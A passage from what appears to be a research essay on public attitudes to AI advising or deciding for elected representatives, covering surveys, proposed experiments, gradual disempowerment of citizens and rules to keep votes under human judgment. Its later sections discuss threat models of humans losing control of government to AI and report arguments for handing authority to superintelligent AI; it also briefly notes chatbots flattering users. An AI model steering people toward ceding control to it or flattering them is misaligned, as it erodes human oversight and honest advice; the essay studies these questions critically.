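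People's refusal to let AI decide fits better with loss of control and with beliefs about democracy. People felt a loss of control even when AI improved public services, and beliefs about democracy mattered most at this level in König's survey. The evidence for loss of control is stronger because it comes from experiments, while the evidence for beliefs about democracy comes from one survey in one country.

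These two explanations are also difficult to tell apart. Someone who says that only elected people should decide may mean that voters must be able to remove whoever is in charge, in which case they might accept an AI that voters could switch off. Or they may mean that citizens should be governed by fellow citizens, in which case they would still object to the AI.

One experiment could separate all five explanations. Participants would read about a decision on a local housing plan, with the same result every time, and then rate how acceptable the decision was. The researchers would vary four details at random:

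- The elected member decides after hearing AI's advice, AI decides, or an unelected human expert decides.
- Whoever decides has a record of results that is either as good as a typical member's or clearly better.
- Constituents either can or cannot force a new decision.
- Either a person or AI reads and answers what constituents send in.

Participants would answer questions about AI in general and the purpose of democracy a few weeks before the experiment. If a better record made AI as acceptable as the member, the main concern would be competence. If the power to force a new decision had that effect, the main concern would be control, and if a human reader did, it would be the wish to be heard. Responses to the expert would best distinguish the remaining two explanations. If people rejected the expert as firmly as the AI, they would be objecting to unelected decision-makers in general. If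 they accepted the expert but rejected the AI whatever its record and safeguards, dislike of AI would be the more likely reason, especially if those who had disliked it weeks earlier objected most. Repeating the experiment with a research briefing in place of the decision would show whether the reasons change when the stakes are lower.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026) describes a registered experiment that presents about 1,500 Americans with uses of AI such as autonomous weapons and AI judges, with or without human oversight, and measures how much better the AI would have to perform before they supported it. The same question would be useful for AI in parliament, because it would distinguish people who would accept AI if it performed well enough from people who would reject it however well it performed.

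The experiment on the housing plan would need a large sample to answer the important question of whether a safeguard shrinks the gap between AI and the member. With 2,400 participants, 800 would read about each decision-maker, and half of each group would also read that constituents could force a new decision. That is enough to reliably detect a change in the gap of about 0.28 standard deviations. If the gap were 0.7, as it was between AI assistance and AI decisions in Britain, this sample would be large enough to detect a safeguard that closed two fifths of it. Detecting one that closed only a tenth would require about 38,000 people.

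## Whether the line moves as people use AI more

Most of the evidence so far comes from asking people once, while AI use has spread quickly. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of US adults who never use AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. If people become more accepting of AI as they get used to it, the limits König found in 2021, or even those Pickering and colleagues found in 2024, may already be out of date.

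### Three kinds of stability

Opinion on AI in politics can be stable in three senses. Individuals may keep their views. The public average may stay the same while individuals change their minds, as long as equal numbers move in each direction. Or people may still rank tasks in the same order, accepting AI advice more than AI decisions, even if support for both has risen.

Suppose that 40 out of 100 people accept AI advising politicians and 10 accept AI making decisions. If the figures are the same two years later but the 10 are different people, individuals have changed their minds while the average has stayed the same. If instead 60 accept advice and 30 accept decisions, acceptance of both has risen by 20 points, but advice is still ahead by 30 points.

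A US survey shows that change can occur in one of the first two senses without the other. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports interviews with 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The share of the public expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over ten years hardly changed, going from 42% to just under 40%. But the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, so many individuals must have changed their answers.

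Some of that movement is probably noise. Even people's reports of how often they had used AI in the past month correlated at only 0.66 between the two interviews. Some people had changed their habits, but others may just have guessed differently. A third interview would help separate real changes of mind from careless answers, because only the real changes tend to add up over time.

Opinions on a more specific question moved much faster. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months, with a similar rise among people who took part both times. Views on AI in parliament are also specific, and many people have probably never had a reason to form one. Those views could therefore change even if general opinion of AI stays steady.

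### Why separate polls don't make a trend

Two American polls from autumn 2026 asked different questions about AI and the elections, so comparing their results can mislead. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late September survey by the polling centre AP-NORC, in which 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that Pew Research Center found three weeks later that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections.

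The AP-NORC and Pew surveys asked different questions, so their results don't show that use fell by more than half just before an election. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, and it asked about AI in general, which could include the summaries at the top of search results. Pew asked about chatbots, and about what people were doing at the time.

Even a single pollster's figures can be hard to compare. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who have used chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. But Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) notes that the question changed in 2026, and that earlier surveys asked it only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots. NORC also found a rise, so use has almost certainly grown, but part of the 16-point increase may come from the change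 in how the question was asked.

Repeating a question word for word doesn't make the answers fully comparable over time, because the meaning of "AI" has changed. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* calls it a "varied and shifting concept". A German who answered König's questions in 2021 could not have pictured ChatGPT. If the same person answered differently today, they might have changed their mind about AI in politics or only their idea of what AI is.

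No known panel study tracks what people think of elected representatives using AI, and no known survey has put an identically worded question about it to new samples over time. Pickering and colleagues adapted König's questions for different countries, which doesn't show whether opinion has changed in any one of them. Their later comparison of Britain and Japan, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), is about civil servants' work, so it can't serve as a repeat measurement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) is the second round of a national survey, with 3,513 UK residents. Adding König's six questions to future rounds would show within a few years whether opinion in Britain is changing.

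Comparing the order in which people rank tasks is safer, because the comparison can be made within each survey. In Germany in 2021 and in Britain and Japan in 2024, people rated AI that decides below AI that advises. The questions differed too much to show whether support rose between those years. The evidence for stability is strongest for this ranking, but it is still limited to three countries at two dates.

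### More familiar and less keen

The longest-running polls on AI in general give little evidence that people warm to it as they get used to it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

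Gallup found that 40% thought AI did more harm than good in 2023. Opinion then improved before falling back to where it had started, so it did not decline steadily as Gallup's title suggests. Pew Research Center (2026) found even less movement. In June 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 52% a year later, a difference small enough to be chance.

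In the Gallup series, the share of Americans who think AI performs worse than people fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. People came to think AI was more capable, but not that it does less harm. If the same happens in politics, voters may not become happier about their representative using a chatbot, even if it writes excellent briefings.

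None of these questions mentioned politicians. The closest evidence over time on AI making decisions is the two-wave survey described earlier, in which people became less willing to let AI grant loans or release prisoners.

### What voters ask chatbots

Citizens' own behaviour may be a better guide to the limits of what they will accept than their opinions are. In 2026, voters in Britain and the United States used AI for politics much as they say representatives should, more to look things up than to make decisions.

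*From chatbots to the ballotbox* (Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Scots in the week before the 2026 Scottish Parliament election. Of those surveyed, 71% had never used a chatbot for anything to do with the election, and the figure was nearly 90% among people over 65. Around one in ten had used one to research parties' policies, learn about candidates or check claims.

*How AI is shaping elections* (Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, 2026), a London School of Economics blog post, reports the answers of 2,137 UK adults to similar questions. Respondents generally trusted political information from AI, except for help with voting decisions. They were also least likely to expect to use AI for help with voting in future, though 14% were open to it.

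The table compares a common way of looking up information with using AI to choose a candidate or party. The Pew figures come from *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) and have been recalculated as shares of all adults.

| Survey | Looking things up | Help deciding how to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland, May 2026 | about 10% (policies, candidates or fact-checking) | 7% |
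| UK, 2026 (Yousefi and colleagues) | 33.5% (a specific political issue) | 4.5% |
| US, September 2026 (AP-NORC, including plans) | 21% (a candidate or ballot issue) | 10% |
| US, October 2026 (Pew) | about 6% (candidates' positions) | about 3% |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable, but within every row fewer people used AI to decide. This could partly reflect need, since a loyal party voter may want to check a claim but never want advice on how to vote, but reluctance also matters. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, and 38% were completely uncomfortable. *Don't ask AI for election advice* (De León, Votta and colleagues, 2025) found that 77% of more than 1,000 Dutch citizens were unlikely to ask AI for advice on candidates, parties or election issues.

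These figures also don't clearly show that use is growing. Yousefi and colleagues found that 20% of respondents get political information from chatbots, compared with 9% in a 2024 survey, and suggest that the share may have more than doubled. But the samples were different, and 93% of Yousefi and colleagues' respondents had used a chatbot. Luxton and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of 13% for eligible voters who had used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote, and the rise looks much smaller when measured from that figure.

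### Trusting a chatbot with one's own questions

Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* and found that 63% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about elections. That share was higher than for newspapers and television or for social media, but lower than for online search, experts, and friends and family.

This seems to conflict with the Scottish survey, in which only 13% considered AI's political information completely or very accurate. Most of the gap comes from how favourable an answer had to be to count in each survey's figure. Only 16% of Enock and Margetts's respondents trusted chatbots "very much" on elections, which is close to the Scottish figure.

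Chatbot use was by far the strongest predictor of trust in chatbots. Enock and Margetts write that people who used chatbots at least weekly were between 3.27 and 4.54 times more likely to trust them, depending on the subject. These figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate the difference if read as ratios of people. For elections, they imply that very roughly 73% of regular users trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 41% of everyone else.

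No known survey has asked the same people whether they trust a chatbot with their own questions and whether they would accept one in a representative's office. The two answers are probably related, because general feelings about AI carry over from one use to another. But the British figures suggest that many people would trust a chatbot with their own questions and still object to a representative using one. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 75% of British adults objected to ministers regularly using chatbots. If 63% of the same public trusted chatbots on elections, at least 38% would have to hold both views, since the two groups add up to 138%.

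That minimum is probably too high, because 93% of the respondents Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. If only 45% of the whole public trusted chatbots on elections, the minimum overlap would be 20% of adults.

A person can reasonably hold both views. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He chose the questions and described his own principles. He also knew that the chatbot tended to flatter him, and called it "kind of a people pleaser". If it had misled him, it would have affected only one vote. Johnson's senator could use ChatGPT just as carefully, but Johnson would not see the conversation, and the senator would be voting on behalf of the whole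 state.

In the Scottish survey, 13% of 16- to 24-year-olds had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, while 53% would be less likely to vote for a party or candidate that had used AI in its campaign. These may be different people, since the two figures add up to only 66%. Even so, an age group can be relatively keen on using AI for its own choices and still be less likely to vote for politicians who use it.

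### What greater familiarity would predict

In Pickering and colleagues' 2024 survey, people who agreed more strongly with the statement "I know how AI can help me" were more supportive of AI that makes decisions. We can use the coefficients to estimate how support would change if everyone's agreement rose by two points and the relationship held.

| Support for AI deciding, from 1 to 5 | UK | Japan |
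|---|---|---|
| Average in 2024 | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Difference for each point of agreement | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Predicted average after a two-point rise | 1.50 | 2.53 |

The British rise would be about 0.12 standard deviations, which few people would notice. The Japanese rise would be about 0.29, enough to lift support for AI decisions slightly above the 2.48 that AI assistance scored in 2024. Assistance would still have more support than AI decisions, because in Japan the statement was linked about as strongly to support for assistance, which would rise too. Both publics would remain below the midpoint of 3. At 0.05 per point, Britain would need a rise of about 32 points to reach it, many times the length of the scale.

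This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the coefficients compare different people at one time. People may have learned how AI can help them because they already liked it, or curiosity about technology may explain both answers. The calculation also holds everything else constant, but learning to use AI may lead someone to see it as more beneficial, which would raise the prediction, or as more frightening, which would lower it.

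An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people use AI and 60% of them accept it in politics, while only 10% of the other 70 do, for a total of 25 people. Then 30 of the non-users start using AI because their employers require it. Anyone who expects them to become as accepting as the existing users will predict a total of 40. If the new users keep their old opinions, the total stays at 25, and acceptance among users falls from 60% to 35%.

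Randomly giving some people experience of AI would avoid this problem. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) did something close to this. It randomly assigned participants to research political topics with a chatbot or with ordinary internet search, and measured their knowledge, trust and beliefs before and after. The study was not about AI in parliament, but researchers could add the two questions from Britain and Japan to such a trial.

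A single session would be a poor substitute for years of regular use. A better trial would recruit people who seldom use AI, give a random half of them a subscription and regular help for a year, and ask everyone several times how far they accept AI giving advice and making decisions. Anthis and colleagues gave all their participants direct experience of being represented by an AI agent, so they had no comparison group without it.

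### What could push acceptance up or down

Habit is the most obvious thing that could make people more accepting of AI, and heavy users are more positive about it, but most still want limits on it. In the first Annenberg survey, 36% of heavy users expected AI to make government services more effective, compared with 12% of people who had not used AI in the past month. But 60% of heavy users also thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, only slightly below the 67% of non-users.

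Better systems should also help, particularly with research and casework, but they will still make some visible mistakes. Pickering and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm that performs well overall after seeing it make even minor errors. Before the 2026 midterms, chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Accurate briefings go unreported, but if a member repeated a chatbot's error in a debate, opponents would publicise it.

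Suspicions of political bias could have a similar effect, as the experiment with warnings about ChatGPT showed. In Scotland, 40% of respondents thought AI's political information was biased, rising to 48% of those aged 16 to 24. Luxton and colleagues conclude that the heaviest users are the most sceptical, and suggest that familiarity may teach people about AI's limitations, but they give figures by age rather than by how much people use AI. Only 16% of the youngest group often used AI for election information, so at least two thirds of those in it who saw bias were not frequent users.

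These forces may also work at different speeds, since habit builds slowly and news of a scandal can reach the whole country in a day. A period of rising acceptance would not prove that the public had settled on a new limit, because early success can hide a loss of control that people object to once they notice it.

### Age and generation

In IE University's 2024 survey, young Europeans were far more willing than older ones to trust an app to vote for them. Many people expect acceptance to rise as younger generations replace older ones, and it will if the difference comes from generation, because today's young people will keep their views as older people die. If the difference comes from age, they will grow more cautious as they get older, and the public average need not change. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, because everyone who is 20 in a given year was born at about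 the same time.

Events can also change minds at all ages at once, and recently they seem to have mattered more than either. In the Gallup series, the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. People turning 18 can't explain all of the rise, because only two of the group's twelve birth years, about 17% of its members, are replaced in two years. Even if every newcomer thought AI did more harm than good and nobody who left did, the share would have risen by 17 points, less than the actual 20. Leaving aside sampling error, some people who were in the group in both years must have changed their minds, and they probably account for most of the rise.

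Young people now combine heavy use with a low opinion of AI. McClain (2026) reports in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* that young adults are more likely than older Americans to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. In Britain, Enock and Margetts found that among people who used chatbots about equally often, older people were slightly more likely to trust chatbots on elections. IE University's figures from 2024 may therefore be a poor guide to what young voters would accept today.

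Generational change would be slow in any case. In Japan, support for AI in politics was very roughly half a point lower at age 70 than at age 20, or 0.01 points per year of age. If the whole difference came from generation, and the population's average age stayed the same, support would rise by about 0.01 points a year. At that rate, Japanese support for AI that decides would take nearly 80 years to rise from 2.21 to the midpoint of the scale.

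## Whether public limits could support norms against human disempowerment

Some researchers worry that humans could lose influence over their governments without any machine seizing power. If most people object to AI deciding votes, that shared objection might protect against this. Whether it would work depends on how people lose influence, and on what turns an opinion into a rule that politicians follow.

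### Losing influence by small steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens partly because they need them. States have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gave governments reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Citizens also steer the state openly by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's dependence on them may matter more. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it.

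The closest example is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income. It can buy the loyalty of the army and a small elite, and has less reason to listen to everyone else. If AI produced most of a country's wealth, taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil.

States also depend on the people inside them. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse an order. A caseworker who reads forty letters about the same landlord may keep pressing the representative to act, whereas software will raise the matter only if someone has set it up to. Replacing any one of these people may save money and improve the service, so states could come to depend less on people without anyone intending it.

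Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live well and still vote, but have less and less say. Politicians ostensibly still decide, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep basic freedoms or meet basic needs.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Societies might instead slow or redirect it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the problem would be enough, because companies can use some of their profits from AI to influence policy and public opinion. A firm limit on what representatives hand over to AI would be one way to interrupt the process.

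### A preference, a norm and a rule

Surveys measure preferences, which may not affect what anyone does. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule people follow because they believe that most others follow it, and that most others think they should too and may punish them if they don't. Without those beliefs, even people who approve of the behaviour may give it up.

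Every member of a parliament might privately think they should decide for themselves how to vote, yet believe that their colleagues let AI decide and that nobody minds. They would then share a preference but have no norm. Conversely, members who would happily let AI decide may hold back because they think voters would be appalled.

A formal rule is written down and may carry an official penalty, but people may not follow it. Article 27 of the French constitution requires members of parliament to vote in person, but for decades deputies in the chamber cast votes for absent colleagues by turning their voting keys. In 1987 the Constitutional Council ruled that this practice would void a law only if votes recorded against the absent members' wishes had changed the result.

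The argument that public limits could protect human influence needs five premises:

1. Most people draw a line between AI that advises representatives and AI that decides for them.
2. The line will last as AI improves and people get used to it.
3. People can find out when a representative crosses it.
4. Representatives who cross it pay a price.
5. Keeping representatives on the right side of it preserves real influence.

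### A line that people share and keep

The main objection to the first premise is that people draw the line in different places, and a norm won't work if people disagree about what breaks it. The gap in acceptance between AI advising and AI deciding is wide in Britain and narrow in Japan, and most British adults reject even some uses where AI only advises.

People don't have to agree about every use of AI to support a norm against letting it decide for representatives. König's German data formed a strong scale, meaning that people who reject AI advice nearly always reject AI decisions too. Someone who would ban chatbots from parliament and someone who likes AI briefings can therefore both condemn a member who lets AI decide their votes.

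American polling on AI in general points the same way. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research survey of just over 2,000 adults, in which 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 67% took a negative view of a future run by AI. Teslo is a critic of giving AI control, and the questions were not about parliament, but the majorities are large.

There is less evidence that the public's limit will last, since the data come from three countries at two dates. People may also accept each small step towards AI doing representatives' work because it works, and object only when they can no longer reverse it. Norms can outlive the opinions that created them, so representatives who still believed that voters would be furious would go on deciding for themselves how to vote, even after most voters had stopped caring. However, such a norm can collapse as soon as a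 poll corrects that belief.

### Whether anyone can see the line being crossed

People are barely better than chance at recognising AI-written text. Suvanto and colleagues cite studies in which readers were right 50–55% of the time. Software does better, but its mistakes could ruin reputations. When their detector checked British texts from early 2026 paragraph by paragraph, about one in seven of its flags may have been wrong. A stricter setting removed nearly all false alarms on texts from 2021, but left about a tenth of those texts unclassified.

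A perfect detector of AI-written text might flag a speech that a member spent an hour arguing over with a chatbot, but it couldn't flag a vote that followed an AI's one-line recommendation, because a vote contains no text. Some of the most harmless uses of AI are therefore the easiest to find. Several of the cases described earlier came to light by luck, such as when someone on a train saw an MP using ChatGPT, and others because a politician mentioned them, as Sweden's prime minister did.

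A parliament could learn more by supplying the AI tools itself and recording how members used them. The records would show whether a member had asked for objections to a bill or had only asked what to do. But members who feared that opponents might read their questions would stop asking the useful ones, such as whether their own party's bill was likely to fail.

Publicising violations can also weaken a norm, because norms depend on people believing that others follow them. A Canadian member who reads that AI may have written a fifth of recent speeches learns that many colleagues are using it. If none of them faces consequences, the member may reasonably conclude that the norm no longer exists.

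### Whether crossing the line costs anything

Many people tell pollsters they would punish politicians for using AI, but in Jungherr and colleagues' experiment even deceptive use did not make Americans like the candidate's party less.

Research on corruption suggests that voters are more forgiving in real elections than in surveys. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (2020), a meta-analysis by Trevor Incerti, found that corrupt candidates lost about 32 percentage points in survey experiments. In field experiments, which gave voters information about corruption before real elections, the average effect was close to zero. Voters in a real election also weigh other things, such as which party they want in government. Most people would presumably consider using a chatbot less serious than taking bribes, so the penalty for using AI may also be much smaller in elections than in surveys.

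Detection software makes a more direct test possible. Researchers could compare the next election results of members whom a newspaper had named as heavy users of AI with those of similar members it had not named. They would need to allow for other differences between the two groups, since members in trouble may be more likely to use AI.

The penalty needed to deter members from using AI depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose AI gains a member one percentage point of the vote, through faster replies and better speeches, and there is a 5% chance that someone will expose its use before the election. On average, the member gains votes by using AI unless exposure reduces their vote share by more than 20 points. If audits raised the chance of exposure to 50%, any penalty above 2 points would be enough to deter them.

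By the same arithmetic, members do better to hide their use of AI than to admit it. If voters take 3 points from anyone they know has used AI, a member who admits it loses all 3, while one who hides it loses an average of 0.15, because it comes out only one time in twenty. Hiding it would stop being the better choice only if voters punished concealment at least twenty times as harshly as an open admission. Stronger public objection to AI may therefore make members more secretive about using it without reducing how much they use it.

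#### Overloaded offices and ambitious rivals

Some members may break the norm because they can't keep up with their work. The growth of AI-written mail makes this worse, and voters may forgive an overworked office that lets AI send its replies. But the norm does not have to cover everything an office does. If it only required members to decide for themselves how to vote, offices could let AI answer campaign emails and use the time saved to read bills, though they might not.

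Competition is harder to deal with. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist AI to lose out eventually to those who don't. A member who uses AI to answer every letter within a day and speak on every bill will look more hard-working than a colleague who reads and writes everything unaided. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, quotes an OpenAI employee who thinks organisations of every kind end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original aims.

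An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how quickly this could spread. In a parliament of 100 members, one lets AI decide regardless of what anyone else does. A second will do so once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on. The first member's choice sets off the second's, which sets off the third's, until all 100 let AI decide. In another parliament, the only difference is that the second member waits for two colleagues instead of one, so the other 99 members keep judging their own votes. Opinions in the two parliaments are almost identical, and it would be hard to tell them apart by surveying their members.

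The example assumes that members can see what their colleagues do, so secrecy might slow the spread. It also leaves out voters, who can reward a member for explaining a difficult decision well, whereas companies have to compete on cost and speed. A parliament can remove the advantage of breaking ranks by binding all its members at once, but it has no such power over other countries. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to be a strong reason for giving AI more control.

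### When human approval becomes a formality

If voters notice and punish politicians who let AI decide, politicians might respond by approving whatever the AI proposes without thinking about it. They would keep a veto but never use it, so the norm would protect only the appearance of control. The public may not object, because Germans in one experiment found AI-made budgets that politicians had passed about as fair as budgets politicians made themselves.

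Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. It concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight, and that the policies can make faulty systems seem legitimate. A norm that a human must cast every vote could similarly make things worse, because voters who might have worried about AI in parliament would see a person voting and stop asking questions.

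However, people may object if they know that a human is approving decisions without judging them, as reactions to the overworked tax auditor in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment suggest. A norm that humans must judge decisions would therefore be better than a norm that they must sign them, provided that outsiders can tell the difference.

Even real judgment may not be enough, because much of AI's influence comes before members decide. A member may think hard about a bill that AI drafted, using an AI summary of the public's views and an AI forecast of the costs. AI advice can also change the member's "own" view, against which the member weighs that advice, as the earlier calculation of decisional weight showed. The member can still reject the bill, but would struggle to propose an alternative without asking the same system.

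A parliament could test how dependent it had become on AI by working without it for a week each year. If committees could no longer question a minister or amend a bill that week, members would know they had lost abilities they might one day need. The test would also give staff a reason to keep those skills.

The hardest objection comes from the theory of gradual disempowerment itself. If states respond to citizens mainly because they need their taxes and work, careful voting by 650 MPs won't replace that dependence. A state funded by AI might ignore its parliament. But parliament decides how to tax AI companies, who shares in the profits and whether the police may use autonomous weapons. It is one of the few places where people could deliberately replace the influence they are losing elsewhere. Human judgment in parliament therefore looks necessary for keeping that influence, but far from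 sufficient. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

### What parliaments already require

International guidance favours openness and human oversight. The IPU's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments* recommend gradual, well-planned adoption that fits democratic principles. According to Suvanto and colleagues, they also recommend that parliaments label AI-assisted documents with the tool and version used, and that members disclose when and how they use AI. The IPU advises parliaments to write their own rules on disclosure and human oversight of AI-assisted lawmaking. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, written by 22 specialists from 16 countries, also cover transparency and accountability.

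None of this binds members, and Britain's experience shows that recommendations alone can achieve little. Its framework for generative AI in government recommends that all government employees clearly label content made with AI, but Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in ministers' written statements. Some stricter rules exist, such as the US House of Representatives' limits on sharing constituents' details with AI, but they have other purposes.

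Older constitutional rules come closer to reserving votes for human judgment. Under Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law, members of the Bundestag are not bound by orders or instructions and are responsible only to their conscience. This protects members from anyone who tries to make them obey an AI, but it doesn't clearly stop them from choosing to obey one.

Germany's constitution also makes it hard to punish a member of parliament for letting AI decide their vote. Under Article 46, nobody outside the Bundestag may take a member to court or discipline them for how they voted. This stops governments from prosecuting their opponents, and any country that let courts examine whether a vote reflected enough human thought would put that protection at risk. Any penalty would therefore have to come from parliament itself or from the voters.

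### Three rules and one obedient member

Parliaments could write a rule against AI decisions in several ways. A useful test of each version is to apply it to a member who reads none of the bills, follows AI advice on every vote and wants to stay within the rules.

| Rule | How the member could comply | What could expose the member |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI decisions | Press the voting button in person | Evidence that the advice settled every vote |
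| Disclosure of AI use | Declare that AI advised on every vote | Questions about what the member did with the advice |
| Duty to give reasons | Publish reasons that AI wrote | Questioning in person, without AI |

A ban would stop software from casting votes, and could apply to a candidate who openly promised to obey a chatbot. It would also make the limit public, which helps a norm to form. But a member who obeyed a chatbot could say that it only gives advice. A parliament could ask whether the advice played a determining role, as the European Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case, but it would need evidence beyond the voting record.

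Disclosure works better against members who always follow the AI's advice if they must report more than whether they used AI. Once nearly every office uses it, voters will learn nothing from an "AI assisted" label. If members had to publish how often they rejected the AI's advice, those who always followed it would have to report that. Voters still couldn't tell whether these members had thought about the advice, but journalists would know whom to question. The rule would need audits, because otherwise honest members would suffer for their answers while others lied.

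A duty to give one's own reasons comes closest to testing judgment. Written reasons are no use for this, since AI can produce two hundred sets of them in an afternoon. Questioning members in person is more demanding, and a parliament could make it manageable by sampling votes. A committee could pick five of each member's recent votes at random and ask about them on the spot. A member who had considered only half of their votes would have about a 3% chance (0.5 to the power of 5) of being asked only about those, and an obedient member, who had considered none, would have no chance.

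This calculation assumes that questioning reveals who has thought about a bill. Fluent members might bluff, and thoughtful ones might forget the details or explain themselves badly. The committee would also catch members who had followed their party. Those members could reply that they trusted their party's health spokesperson. Voters can assess that reason, especially if they chose the party. A member who trusted a chatbot could say so too, and voters could decide whether they wanted such a representative.

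Oral questioning is therefore the only one of these rules that the obedient member couldn't satisfy as a formality. Parliaments are also least likely to adopt it, because party leaders rely on members who vote as they are told. Parliament could start by questioning members about votes that parties leave to each member's conscience, since nobody can answer that they followed the whip.

### The case for letting AI decide

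A norm that protects human decisions would also protect lazy and dishonest ones, and not everyone wants to protect politicians' judgment. Someone whose council has sold public land to its friends may prefer to have a machine decide, because it has no friends to reward. Albania's prime minister gave his AI minister responsibility for public procurement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that a state run largely by AI might have less low-level corruption and better services.

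People who feel they have no influence now have little reason to fear losing it. But replacing their representative with AI would not by itself give them more influence. Somebody would still choose the system and its goals, and voters can remove a bad representative more easily than they can correct a system they don't understand. Distrust of politicians is a better reason to use AI to expose corruption than to let it govern.

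Other people think that handing over power could be right even if politicians were honest. This became a public dispute in November 2026, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters better than people can, refusing becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer.

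Mills also cited past remarks by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions, even if they made worse ones. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we should not accept handing society over to AI.

Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the issue to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. He also thought the Axios article had blurred the difference between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as designing a drug. Axios stood by its report. Sam Altman of OpenAI had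 already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", so the named executives disagreed less about who should govern than the headlines implied.

Amodei's distinction is harder to apply in a member's office. AI can complete the whole task of reading a bill and recommending a vote. If the member then follows every recommendation, the AI is helping to govern, even though it has only completed tasks.

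Some writers openly defend a handover. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as preferring to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction, but only once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned with human interests. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and asks what democracy would mean after a handover and when most of humanity would have consented to it.

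The comparison with self-driving cars works best where people already agree on the goal. Passengers choose the car's destination, but a vote on assisted dying is partly about what the goal should be. Alexander's supporters could answer that a wise enough AI would also choose better goals. Evidence about performance can't settle that argument, because the two sides disagree about whether being governed well is enough. The surveys suggest that many people think it isn't, though this doesn't prove them right.

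The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball told students that people in AI agree about a handover of control to AI because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. On Bicchieri's account, such a belief can be self-fulfilling, since people who would rather keep control may give it up because they expect everyone else to.

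Mowshowitz thinks the alternatives to a handover are either worse or too unstable to last, apart from not building superintelligent AI at all. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman favour limits on how capable such AI becomes relative to people. Members of parliament can start judging their own votes before that argument is settled. They can still hand over power later if AI proves wiser than they are. If AI could have made better laws in the meantime, waiting would leave people with worse ones. But a parliament that hands over power too early may no longer have the staff, skills or authority to take it back.
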